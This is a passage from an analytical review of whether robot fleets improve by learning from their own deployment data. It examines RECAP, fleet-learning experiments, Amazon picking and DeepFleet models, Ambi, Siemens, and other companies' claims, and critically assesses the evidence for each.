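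Paxton recommends that developers without a varied place to deploy have a good operations team that keeps inventing and recording new tasks. Paxton is more hopeful about the industry as a whole, and expects the growing number of robots to eventually produce enough data for general-purpose machines, even if each deployment adds little. That depends on the robots doing interesting things and on companies sharing what they record, since a company that used only its own data would have only part of the variety.

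### What the sceptics expect

Both sides expect a robot to improve quickly in its first months at a new job, so early gains at one site can't settle the argument. If Paxton is right, the success rate will then level off, and each further percentage point will take many more hours of work. Another packing station with the same goods will also help less than one with different goods, and packing records will do little for a robot learning to fold laundry.

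Garg suggests that companies track how much engineering each new task takes. If a company's tenth job needs as much work as its first, the data from the first nine hasn't helped much. If the tenth job needs less work, that would better support the advocates' case, but the reduction could also come from a better base model that someone else had trained on purpose-collected data. To show that its own deployment data helped, the company would have to start the same job from the same base model with and without that data, and compare the work involved.

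## Experiments in which robot fleets learn from their own work

Both sides of the argument expect a robot to get better at a job it keeps doing. They disagree about how far the improvement goes, and neither can tell by reasoning alone how much human help it takes. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both, on tasks ranging from folding T-shirts to brewing tea. All three come from developers with a stake in the result: Physical Intelligence ran one, and employees of the robot maker AgiBot worked on the other two.

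### RECAP scores each action

A robot that copies its own attempts will copy its mistakes too, so its training must identify which actions helped. The outcome of the whole attempt is a poor guide to that. Amin and colleagues point out that when a robot has trouble inserting a portafilter (the handled basket that holds ground coffee) into an espresso machine, the actual mistake may have been a bad grip much earlier.

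Their method, called RECAP, looks for such moments with the value function, the model that predicts the remaining score at any point in an attempt. The *advantage* of an action compares that prediction before and after the action:

A = (points over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

During fine-tuning, N is 50 steps, or one second of movement. Since the robot loses one point per step, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose the robot is 1,000 steps from finishing when it reaches for the portafilter. If a good grip leaves it 900 steps from finishing one second later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot has saved a second. If it fumbles and is now 1,100 steps away, the advantage is −150.

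One round of RECAP then goes like this:

1. The current policy attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot.
2. The developers retrain the value function on all the data collected for the task.
3. They label the actions with the highest advantage as good and the rest as bad. Usually about 40% of the new data counts as good. Human corrections always do.
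4. They fine-tune the policy on everything, with the labels as an extra input, and start the next round.

The starting policy comes from demonstrations, all of them labeled good. In later training, Amin and colleagues hide the label 30% of the time, so the policy learns both how it usually acts and how it acts when asked to do well. They can then combine the two:

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | good, o) / π(a | o)]^β

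Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. With β = 1, the default in their tests, the formula reduces to running the policy with the label set to "good". A larger β exaggerates the differences between good actions and ordinary ones, and high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

The tests compared the final policy with one that had learned only from the earlier training and demonstrations. For making espresso and folding button-up shirts, adding data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled throughput and cut failures by about half. Success was above 90% on every task except the shirts. In a blog post, Amin and colleagues also write that the espresso success rate more than doubled. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because if failures halved and ended below 10%, the robot was already succeeding about 80% of the time.

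The most realistic test took place at a factory, where three robots assembled cardboard boxes. Throughput fell after the first round of learning, then reached about twice its starting level after the second. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and at labeling it within the 600-second limit, and most failures came from running out of time. In one uninterrupted run, the system made only 59 boxes, but the factory used them to package chocolates.

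It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the robot's own attempts. Espresso training used 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with human corrections. For the boxes, Amin and colleagues report 600 autonomous attempts in each round in their main text, but call the same 600 demonstrations in their appendix. In another test, they trained the robot to always fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and it reached 97%. They say in the main text that this took no corrections, but list more than 650 correction episodes in the appendix.

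The cleanest evidence comes from a task with T-shirts and shorts. Demonstrations had produced a policy that was reliable but slow, so the developers labeled only the top 10% of the data as good. Four robots together made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any corrections, and throughput rose by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, so the second mostly made the robot faster. If attempts ended at the 200-second limit, all 600 took at most 33 hours of robot time. This suggests that a robot can get considerably faster at a job it already does fairly well without further demonstrations.

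The paper doesn't include a comparison with a policy trained on the same number of hours of new demonstrations. Hausman has said that more demonstrations had stopped helping, but the paper doesn't measure this. RECAP is also better at refining a strategy than at finding a new one, because it relies on random variation in the robot's movements and on people's corrections to discover new ways of doing a task.

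### Learning While Deploying trains during the shift

Amin and colleagues collect a batch of data, retrain and repeat. AgiBot has worked on shortening that cycle. Its SOP system connects a fleet of robots to a learner in the cloud, which trains a shared policy on the robots' experience and sends them updates while they work. Wang and colleagues built Learning While Deploying by adding a reinforcement learning method to SOP.

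The method starts with a *critic*, a model that scores one second of proposed movement in a given situation. The reward is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. The score shrinks by 0.01% for every time step remaining before success. At 30 steps a second, a guaranteed success one minute away scores about 0.84, and one five minutes away about 0.41. The critic therefore gives higher scores to actions that finish the job sooner.

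To train the critic, the system compares its score for a movement with the prospects one second later. The target is

y = r + γ^H × Quantile_τ(V(next situation)),

where r is any reward received during that second, γ = 0.9999 is the discount per step, and H = 30 is the number of steps. V is a second model. It predicts a whole range of scores for a situation, because different robots have tried different things there. Taking an average would hide rare successes. If eight out of ten recorded ways of pouring tea ended in a spill, the average says the situation is bad, while a high quantile shows that it can still turn out well. The setting τ decides how optimistic to be. It starts from a base of 0.6 in early training and 0.9 once the robots are working, and the system lowers it when the predicted scores are widely spread.

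The last step is to change the policy. The critic can indicate in which direction a small change to a movement would raise its score. The policy should move in that direction without straying too far from what it learned from demonstrations, so the method aims for

π*(a | s) ∝ π_demo(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where Q is the critic's score and λ sets how strongly it counts. This is awkward in practice because the policy builds each movement from random noise over several small steps, and passing a correction back through all of them is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues use a technique called adjoint matching, which turns the correction into a separate target for each small step.

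Before the fleet started work, the system trained on 652.5 hours of existing data. About half was demonstrations. Another 128 hours came from older policies at work, including their failures. In the remaining 188 hours, people explored ways the tasks could go wrong. Then 16 two-armed robots worked for four hours, producing about 60 hours of new data. Four robots restocked groceries, and the other twelve made tea, juice and cocktails or packed shoes. The learner sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically reached the learner in 41 seconds, and a new policy typically reached a robot in 38 seconds.

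| Method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitating interventions | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, as adapted by Wang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the fleet started work | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The grocery tasks had little room for improvement. On the long tasks, 60 hours of new data removed more than half of the remaining shortfall, though it added only 9% to the existing data. The final policy also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

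On the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and nothing for a failure, then averaged the points. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the drinks were served. A robot that completes seven of eight steps cleanly and then drops the cup scores 0.875 without serving the drink. Wang and colleagues don't report how many trials each score rests on or how often the whole order came out right, which a café owner would want to know.

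When the fleet started work, the researchers changed the data, but they also gave the policy extra training and made the critic more optimistic. Some of the new data came from people taking over from the robots, and the paper doesn't give the proportion. The learning method also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the range of scores with a single number, online learning raised the long-task score only from 0.72 to 0.78, half the gain of the full method.

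### Collective Experience Learning searches for the right successes

With larger fleets, human corrections become a bottleneck, because somebody has to watch every robot. In October 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI tried to do without them. Their approach, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* calls Collective Experience Learning, trains only on the fleet's own successes and has four steps:

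1. Robots attempt the task, and operators mark each attempt as a success or failure. Successful attempts go into a shared store that drops the oldest ones as it fills up.
2. A vision model that stays fixed during training turns every camera frame into a list of numbers, to which the system adds the positions of the robot's joints. Frames that show similar scenes and postures get similar numbers.
3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It slides this clip along each stored success to find the best match, which can last up to twice as long as the clip. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second on either side.
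4. Actions inside those matches get a higher weight, and the policy trains on actions in proportion to their weights.

The weight of action sequence i after a failure is

w_i(new) = 0.88 × w_i(old) + (the share of the sequence inside a match).

New recordings start with a sampling weight of 0.5. After one failure, the weight of a sequence entirely inside a match rises to 1.44 and the weight of one outside falls to 0.44, so the policy practices the matching sequence about three times as often. If robots keep knocking the lid over when they close a box, the policy practices more and more on recordings in which the lid went on properly.

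The researchers tested five tasks on AgiBot's two-armed G2 robots: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. Packing takes two to three minutes and involves placing five items and closing the lid. All five policies started from a model trained on demonstrations and then on human corrections. With the largest fleet tried for each task, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The success rate for packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots.

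Most of the improvement, however, had already come from human corrections, and the new method replaces them only for the final gains. After training on demonstrations alone, the average success rate was 36.3%, and packing succeeded in only 2 of 120 trials. The team raised packing to 79.2% using 978 successful attempts in which people controlled the robot more than half of the time.

The final policies also outperformed people steering the same robots remotely. Six operators averaged 75% on packing, with individual scores ranging from 25% to 95%. Someone packing phones by hand would presumably do much better.

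The team gives a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. For a small training step of size η, the success rate rises by at least

η(μ + κ) − (λη²/2)‖G‖².

μ is the benefit of imitating successes, and κ is the extra benefit of concentrating on the stages where the robot fails most. The last part is a penalty for taking too large a step. In the simplified model behind the proof, a successful example from a stage that fails 20% of the time helps four times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time. Because μ is positive, even plain imitation of successes should help a little.

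In practice, sampling the successes evenly with the search turned off made the policy worse. With 16 robots packing phones, this version reached 64.2%, well below the starting policy, while the full method reached 86.7%. The proof covers only one tiny step using successes from the current policy, whereas the real system takes many steps and also trains on older attempts. Other changes to the full method also lowered its result. Leaving out the extra second on either side of a match gave 57.5%, letting old weights fade faster gave 70.8%, and sending out new policies every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%.

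These results weaken the claim that deployment naturally improves a robot. Four of the six variations on the method left the policy worse than before, even though all the versions learned from robots doing the same job. A company that logs its fleet's successes and trains on them could easily end up with a worse product.

### How each team tested its rivals

Both AgiBot experiments used RECAP as a comparison, and it did badly in both. It scored 0.77 on Wang and colleagues' long tasks. On packing phones it reached 75.0%, which was worse than the policy it started from. Neither experiment used RECAP the way Physical Intelligence did.

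Wang and colleagues trained one RECAP policy for all eight tasks, although RECAP's developers fine-tuned a separate policy for each. They gave it a generous two rounds of about 60 hours of robot attempts, but not the 316 hours of older attempts and deliberate failures that they used for their own method. *Learning from Fleet Experience* ran RECAP for one round instead of several, with a smaller value function and a starting policy that had never trained with "good" and "bad" labels. RECAP also had only 458 new packing attempts to learn from, compared with the 9,834 produced in the 96-robot run.

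Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two established reinforcement learning methods on the same T-shirt data, and both methods performed far worse than RECAP. One normally collects fresh data after every small update, which is impractical with physical robots, and the team had to tightly limit the size of its updates to keep training stable. So each team has shown that its own method improves on its own starting policy, but how the methods rank against each other is still unknown.

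One of these side comparisons tested RLT, a method that trains a small add-on to adjust the main policy's movements. It ran on a single robot for about 40 packing attempts, with a person in control for roughly 40% of the data. Success rose from 79.2% to 85.0%, almost as high as the 86.7% that 16 robots reached without corrections. At the pace of the 96-robot run, those 16 robots would have made about 1,600 attempts. A few hours of a skilled operator's attention can therefore sometimes improve a policy about as much as a day's work by a small fleet. However, RLT didn't help on every task, and on the stool it did slightly worse than the starting policy.

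### More robots or more data

The advocates' strongest prediction is that larger fleets learn better, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* measures this most directly. Each figure below is the percentage of the 120 test trials that succeeded.

| Robots in training | Packing | Charging | Stool | T-shirts | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2 | 60.0 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| 2 | – | 40.0 | – | – | – |
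| 4 | 50.8 | 90.0 | – | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| 8 | 70.8 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| 16 | 86.7 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 32 | 92.5 | – | 93.3 | – | – |
| 64 | 95.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 96 | 98.3 | – | – | – | – |

On every task, the smallest fleet ended up with a worse policy than it started with. The drop was tiny for flowers and T-shirts, but large for packing and charging. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes don't cover enough of the situations in which the robot fails. If so, this kind of learning makes the policy worse when the fleet is below a minimum size, which differs from task to task. Four robots were enough for charging, while packing needed more than eight.

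Packing kept improving above that minimum. In 120 trials, failures fell from 59 with four robots to 35, 16, 9 and 6 as the fleet doubled repeatedly to 64, and then to 2 with 96. Failures fell by roughly half with each doubling, though a difference as small as 6 against 2 could be luck. There is no sign of the early plateau that Garg's formula allows for, but each further improvement takes more robots. If the pattern continued, raising the success rate from 98.3% to the 99.9% that some customers want would take about 1,600 robots working the same hours.

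Larger fleets also had more data and computing resources, so the number of robots does not explain all of this. Every robot worked for the same length of time, so a fleet six times as large collected about six times as much data. The listed settings give the system one training process for every four robots, and each process has its own store of recordings. A fleet of 96 could therefore keep about 2,400 packing attempts available for training, compared with about 400 for a fleet of 16.

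To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare 16 robots working for six days with 96 robots working for one day, using the same computing setup. None of the three experiments did this. If the two policies performed equally well, a small company could catch up with a large one by collecting data for longer. If the larger fleet's policy performed better, variety among robots would be useful in itself, and a rival would need a large fleet to match it.

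In the stage of training that used human corrections, success at assembling the stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on the test robots when the team collected corrections on only one robot, but rose to 80.0% when it collected them on four. The policy trained on one robot's corrections probably adapted too closely to that machine's surroundings and one operator's habits, as the researchers suggest. A shortage of data could explain a failure to improve, but it doesn't easily explain such a large drop. Even robots of the same model differ, and during the 96-robot run some succeeded most of the time while others mostly failed.

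This suggests that the first few robots add something that more hours on a single robot would not. It is weaker evidence about going from 16 to 96, especially because all the robots worked at a single site, on the same task with similar objects. Robots spread across 96 warehouses would encounter far more variety. Adding robots also stopped helping when people had to supply the corrections. For the stool, success fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16, perhaps because the operators couldn't watch them all properly.

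### What would carry over to a customer's site

During the 96-robot run, operators reset the scene after each practice attempt at packing phones and marked the outcome, at a rate of 24 attempts a minute. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were moving at any time, partly because others were waiting for a reset. Amin and colleagues also relied on people for labels and resets.

Some workplaces would need much less of this labor. On a packing line, the next order arrives by itself, and automatic checks can mark many outcomes. After a failure, though, someone still has to pick up the dropped phone, and the customer bears the cost. The 96-robot run began with a packing policy that failed about one time in five. Few customers would accept that rate, so a developer would probably have to do this stage of learning in a training hall before delivery. That would make the experiment's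 method closer to a new way of collecting data on purpose than to a by-product of paid work.

The three experiments show robots improving up to a success rate of about 98%, but none shows what happens at the higher rates customers usually demand. Failures get much rarer beyond that point, so a method that uses them to choose what robots practice would have less data.

The tests also varied few conditions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested on new robots, but the T-shirts came in the same three colors as in training. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, clutter and shelf layouts in their grocery tasks, which is closer to conditions in a shop. But their learning period lasted only four hours, and each training run in the larger fleet experiment lasted seven or eight hours. A warehouse's stock and packaging change over months, and a policy that keeps training could drift or lose skills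 in that time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for safety while the robot is acting, which is a serious gap for a system that changes its own behavior near people.

The engineering looks more ready for real use. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The other robots kept working while the system restarted the affected one, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults. Robots didn't wait for each other between updates. The researchers replayed the day's records and found that waiting for every robot to finish before each update would have cut the number of attempts collected to a third.

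No experiment has yet compared autonomous practice, corrections by skilled operators and new demonstrations of the steps that fail most on the same budget. That comparison would be the most useful one for a company deciding where to spend its money. The 96-robot run used 660 hours of robot time, plus the labor of people who reset and labeled the attempts, and only autonomous practice has a measured result at that scale. Production sites also earn revenue while they collect data, but they rarely publish the controlled comparisons needed to show what that data contributed.

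## What working warehouses and factories have shown

A robot may improve at a commercial job because it learned from data it recorded there, or because it received a better gripper or a newer base model. A controlled comparison can separate these causes because it tests two versions that do the same work and differ in one respect. A published study without such a comparison is weaker evidence, but it describes its method well enough for readers to look for other explanations. A company statement that gives a result without explaining how it was measured is the weakest evidence. Most of the controlled comparisons from warehouses tested a new method rather than new data, so even the best evidence often doesn't show whether robots improved by learning from their own data.

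### Amazon's package-picking arms

Amazon's Robin arms lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them on small mobile robots, which carry them off for sorting. Each arm has eight suction cups that it can switch on separately, so it can grip a package in many ways. Engineers originally wrote rules for choosing a package and a grip, such as taking the top package and gripping it near the center. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes replacing some of these rules with a model trained on data from the fleet's own work.

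The team gathered more than 394,000 picks from hundreds of stations, each with camera images and a record of whether it succeeded. Failures were rare, so the team included extra ones, until they made up about 15% of the set. The model estimates the chance that a proposed pick will succeed. It considers how tall the package is, how flat its surface is, how many suction cups would grip it and how well they line up with the surface. It doesn't move the arm itself, so it isn't a policy. The system uses it like this:

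1. Other software finds the packages in the camera image and proposes picks for them.
2. The model scores every pick, and each package gets the score of its best pick.
3. The system ranks the packages by score, then ranks the picks on each package.
4. The robot works down the list and carries out the first pick that the arm can make without hitting anything.

If the best pick on a flat box scores 0.95 and the best on a crumpled bag scores 0.80, the box goes first. Removing it may also make the bag easier to grip.

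Amazon tested this across its fleet, with about 1.16 million picks for each version. The table shows how many succeeded.

| How the robot chose | Picks near the package's center | Picks anywhere on the package |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 92.28% | 90.57% |
| Learned scores | 93.73% | 93.10% |

For picks near the center, using the learned scores reduced failures by about 19%. The benefit was similar in a smaller test of about 180,000 picks, where success rose from 95.02% to 96.20%. One of the counts published for that test is off by 1,000, but the percentages match the number of failures. Li and colleagues also report a 98% success rate for more than 200 million picks in regular use. Because success rates vary so much between tests, only comparisons within a test are very informative.

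This is good evidence that production records were useful, because the hand-written rules didn't use them. It doesn't show that more records would have helped further, or that the same number of picks from a test hall would have been less useful.

Li and colleagues give only thin evidence for their claim that retraining on newer data improved the model. They measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen successful pick a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On picks near the center, a model trained on older data got 0.725 and one trained on newer data got 0.755. But the newer dataset was also about 70% larger, and on picks from all over the package the newer model did no better, getting 0.802 to the older model's 0.807.

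Another comparison is more informative because it kept the amount of data the same. The team replaced about a tenth of the newer picks with ones in which robots had gripped packages at random spots. The score on picks from all over the package rose from 0.802 to 0.848, while the score on picks near the center stayed about the same. A little deliberate variety therefore helped, although a much larger set of ordinary picks had not. This fits Paxton's complaint that robots at work mostly record the same thing, but the varied picks also came from robots at work, which had been instructed to try unusual picks. Such experiments cause more failures for the customer. Under the hand-written rules, gripping at random spots caused about 17 extra failures per thousand picks.

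### How much data the picking model needed

Loose products such as glass bottles, plush toys and books are harder to pick than packages because a bad grip can damage them. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), by another Amazon team, Wang, van Baar and colleagues, describes a model that predicts whether a pick of one of these items will succeed. The team first pretrained the model on 343,000 sets of images from working stations by hiding parts of each image and having the model fill them in, which needs no labels. They then fine-tuned it on about 275,000 picks with known outcomes.

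The new model scored 90.6 on the same kind of ranking test, here on a scale of 0 to 100. A simpler model of the 2023 type, which relies on measurements chosen by experts, scored about 4 points lower. The two models differed in both design and how they used data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The team also ran a test that varied only the number of warehouse images used in pretraining, which comes closer to measuring that effect.

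| Share of warehouse images used | Score | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.43 | – |
| 1% (about 3,400) | 87.90 | 56% |
| 10% | 89.46 | 82% |
| 25% | 90.14 | 93% |
| 50% | 90.38 | 96% |
| 100% (343,000) | 90.60 | 100% |

The first 3,400 images produced more than half of the gain, and the last 171,000 added only 0.22 points. This looks like Garg's declining oil well. A rival with a few stations could collect 3,400 images quickly. But every version in the table also trained on the same 275,000 labeled picks, so the table shows only the value of the extra unlabeled images. Labeled failures may stay valuable for longer.

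The team tested the model live on about 17,000 picks over one week. They write that it could "potentially" reduce failed picks by 38% and amnesty cases, in which an item usually ends up where a person has to fetch it, by 41%. They give no failure counts for either system, so this is much weaker evidence than the 2023 fleet test.

Both predictors choose among picks that other software proposes. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues instead improved the proposals. They made many slightly shifted or rotated copies of each of 1,000 real picks from test stations. The success predictor scored the copies, and a second model learned which small changes raise the score. The robot can apply the second model several times to the same pick. In one example, the predicted chance of success rose from 0.30 to 0.89 after two rounds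 and 0.90 after three.

The trial covered two million picks, half with the adjustments and half without. The adjustments reduced missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%, a drop of about 19%, which the team rounds to 20%. The arm picked up several packages at once more often, in 0.89% of picks instead of 0.84%. That means about 4,300 fewer misses and 500 more multiple picks per million picks.

Li and colleagues call the comparison group a heuristic, or rule-based, baseline, but it already used a learned model to rank its picks. The trial therefore measures the benefit of adjusting picks, and both groups had the same amount of production data. That data still contributed, because the predictor that taught the second model had learned from past picks in industrial use. The trial ran at test stations built to resemble Amazon's warehouses, so it is weaker evidence about live operations than the 2023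 test.

### Adding customers' data to the base model

The clearest test of production data itself comes from two partners of Physical Intelligence. Ultra, a packing company, and Weave, whose robots fold laundry, each compared fine-tuned models pretrained with its own data to ones pretrained without it.

At a San Francisco laundromat, including Weave's data in pretraining made a robot miss two or more grasps in a row 42% less often per full load of laundry, and interventions fell by 50%. Ultra reports higher packing throughput from the same kind of change. These results suggest that fine-tuning alone doesn't teach a model everything it needs about folding or packing. They also suggest that some of the value of a company's data appears only when developers use it in pretraining, which a customer who only fine-tunes a finished model can't do.

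However, the partners wrote these accounts themselves, and the evidence has gaps. One load can be much harder than another, but Weave doesn't say how many it tested. Physical Intelligence doesn't say how much of the added data came from paid work rather than demonstrations. No one tested whether adding the same amount of purpose-collected data would have worked as well.

Weave's robots also needed less help after their base model changed from π0.5 to π0.6. Without the comparison, nobody could have separated the effect of Weave's data from that of the new model, and someone at the laundromat might easily have credited the improvement to the robots' experience there.

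### DeepFleet and the 10% claim

Amazon's mobile robots get in each other's way as they carry shelves and packages around the warehouse floor. In *DEEPFLEET*, Agaskar, Siva and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict this traffic from the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. The models use each robot's position, direction, destination and load, along with the last few seconds of movement, to predict what it will do next, such as drive forward, turn, wait or pick up a shelf. Feeding the predictions back to the models produces a forecast for the next minute.

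The team tried four designs:

- The *robot-centric* model looks at one robot at a time, along with its 30 nearest neighbors and nearby locations and objects.
- The *robot-floor* model also follows individual robots, but lets each one take in information from the whole floor.
- The *image-floor* model treats the floor as a picture, with a pixel for each location, and predicts the next picture.
- The *graph-floor* model treats the floor as a network of locations joined by permitted moves, and passes information along the connections.

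The researchers tested the models on seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, after allowing for differences in timing. The congestion error is the percentage by which a forecast misses the actual share of travel time that robots lose to congestion. If robots lost 10% of their travel time, a congestion error of 3.4% would mean a forecast of about 10.3% or 9.7%.

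| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (meters) | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.11 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 | 14.22% |

The robot-centric model was the most accurate on both measures. It also had the most data, seven times as much as the robot-floor model, so its design may not fully explain its accuracy. The graph-floor model did well for its tiny size, while the image-floor model sometimes showed robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next.

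In further experiments with the robot-centric and graph-floor designs, larger models made smaller errors during training when given the same amount of data. For the graph-floor design, the team worked out how model size and data should grow together. They extrapolated that the best model for 10²² computing operations would have about a billion parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the one they tested, and would be trained on about 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor traffic. This suggests that Amazon can still use more of its records.

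Production data taught these models to predict robot traffic, and more of it would probably improve their predictions. But the models learn to reproduce what the fleet already does, and even a perfect forecast of a traffic jam won't make the robots faster unless another system uses it to reroute them.

Amazon's public claims about DeepFleet go further than the model's published tests. In June 2025, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve its robot fleet's travel time by 10%. That August, Amazon said in an article that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, making their deployment 10% more efficient. Later in the same article, Amazon describes predicting congestion as the initial use and assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal. Agaskar and colleagues report no test of travel time and describe such applications as future work. Amazon may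 have measured the 10% in a trial that it hasn't published.

### Ambi's model and its recorded images

Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, is the main example of his plan to train AI on data from robots that already earn money. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg's *PRIME-1* describes a model that Ambi pretrained on 20 million images from its package-sorting machines. The model learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's, and Ambi then fine-tuned it for two jobs.

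The first job is to estimate how far away things are by comparing two camera images. PRIME-1's error was 19% lower than that of Ambi's previous best model, which had been in production for more than six months. The second job is to predict whether a grip will work, and PRIME-1's error was 16% lower. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because PRIME-1 also has a different design. They also use recorded images, and although a better estimate of distance should help a machine drop fewer packages, the post doesn't report how many it dropped before and after.

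When the team pretrained the model on public image collections instead of Ambi's own, the error in estimating distance was 23% higher. The post doesn't report whether the two sets were the same size, so Ambi's images may have been better or just more numerous. The error also kept falling as the team increased the training data by factors of ten, with no clear sign of leveling off.

This result and that of Amazon's picking model, which gained little from the second half of its images, are both compatible with data that remains useful while each additional image adds less. The two tests measured different tasks, and Satish and colleagues describe their trend as similar to a power law. On such a curve, each further cut of the same proportion in the error takes the same multiple of data. If going from one million images to ten million cuts the error by a fifth, cutting the remaining error by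 a fifth takes a hundred million.

Ambi Robotics said in a press release that the 20 million images in its dataset came from more than 150,000 hours of operation, but the technical post lists 20,000 hours of training data. Ambi may have sampled the images from a much longer period of work. By February 2026, Ambi Robotics (2026) was reporting more than 250,000 production hours and 150 million packages, and advertising "over 99.9% uptime". Uptime is the share of time a machine is available to work, so a machine with that much uptime could still drop packages regularly.

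### A factory test that fell short

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes Siemens's attempt to adapt a general-purpose VLA to one factory job. At a plant in Erlangen, Germany, a two-armed robot had to take a transparent bag from a pile and push it into the space beside a product in a cardboard box. The bag held a manual and a cable, and the box wouldn't close if anything stuck up.

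The team started with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and had about two weeks at the factory. They recorded 2,535 episodes by teleoperation, or about ten hours of data, beginning with easy arrangements of bags and progressing to full, jumbled piles. After each round they fine-tuned and tested the model, and required at least 70% success before starting the next. They also recorded recoveries from common mistakes.

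The final success rates "did not meet expectations", and the team doesn't publish them. It does list the faults in the last two trials, and some attempts had more than one. In 65% of the failures, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot took several bags at once. Poor grips and bags that weren't fully inserted each occurred in 15%.

The result shows that recording at the real site isn't enough by itself. Many failures occurred because the cameras had a poor view, which more hours from the same cameras wouldn't fix. The team also had to give up shaking the bag to settle its contents, as a person would, because the model has no memory and couldn't learn the repeated motion. The data was collected specifically for training, so these problems aren't a failure of learning from deployment.

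One lesson does favor learning from the robot's own attempts. To record recoveries, operators first steered the robot into a mistake, and the team suspects these staged mistakes differed from the ones the policy made by itself. The team recommends letting the policy run and having an operator take over when it fails, but they didn't try this, so the study doesn't show how much it would have helped.

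### What companies say about their own robots

Nomagic makes the most direct claim that deployment data improved a working robot. According to Kahn, the company trained a vision-language-action model on records from its fleet and deployed it for Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. The company used the model for the most common situations in which robots get stuck and request help. Nomagic says this roughly halved the interventions its robots caused.

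That would be a valuable improvement, and Brack.Alltron's owner says the robots can now work through nights and Sundays. But Nomagic doesn't say how long the measurement lasted, how many interventions there were or whether other stations kept running the old system at the same time. Nomagic added both a new kind of model and new training data, so a VLA trained on demonstrations of the same situations might have done just as well.

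Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that simulation and teleoperation can get a model to about 80% success on many tasks, but he doubts they can close the remaining gap at an acceptable cost. In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that companies with working robots can start using a new model sooner because their older software catches its errors. The older software also produces examples the model can learn from. Running the two together is a plausible way to collect failures without annoying customers too much. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the intervention rate measures the combined system and a change in either part could lower it. Nomagic plans to adapt its model to a different gripper, which would test how much of what the model has learned carries over.

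Covariant, a company founded by researchers from Berkeley, made a similar bet earlier. Its robots picked items in customers' warehouses, and in March 2024 it introduced RFM-1, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. The model could generate a short video predicting the result of a given action. Covariant presented it mainly through demonstrations, which couldn't show how much the warehouse data had contributed. That August, Amazon hired three of the founders and about a quarter of the staff, and took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models. Amazon evidently valued the people and models, but the deal doesn't show that Covariant's data had given it a lasting lead. A company with such a lead would have had good reason to remain independent.

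Xiaomi's 98% success rate at fitting nuts is also the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate the effect of production data from the effects of other changes.

Figure's work at BMW has been more disputed, mostly over how many robots were working there. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a fleet of robots doing a complete job at the plant, while BMW said a single robot at a time was loading parts. Adcock rejected the report and threatened to sue. One robot could have worked the 1,250 hours that Figure later reported, which average a little over five hours per weekday.

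A single robot can still do useful work, and by Figure's count its machines loaded more than 90,000 parts. But repeatedly moving similar metal sheets into the same fixture is close to the kind of job that Paxton expects to teach a model very little. Figure has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the BMW recordings. The deployment is therefore evidence that a humanoid can do one production task for months, but not that the recordings improved the model.

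## Whether data from one job improves other jobs

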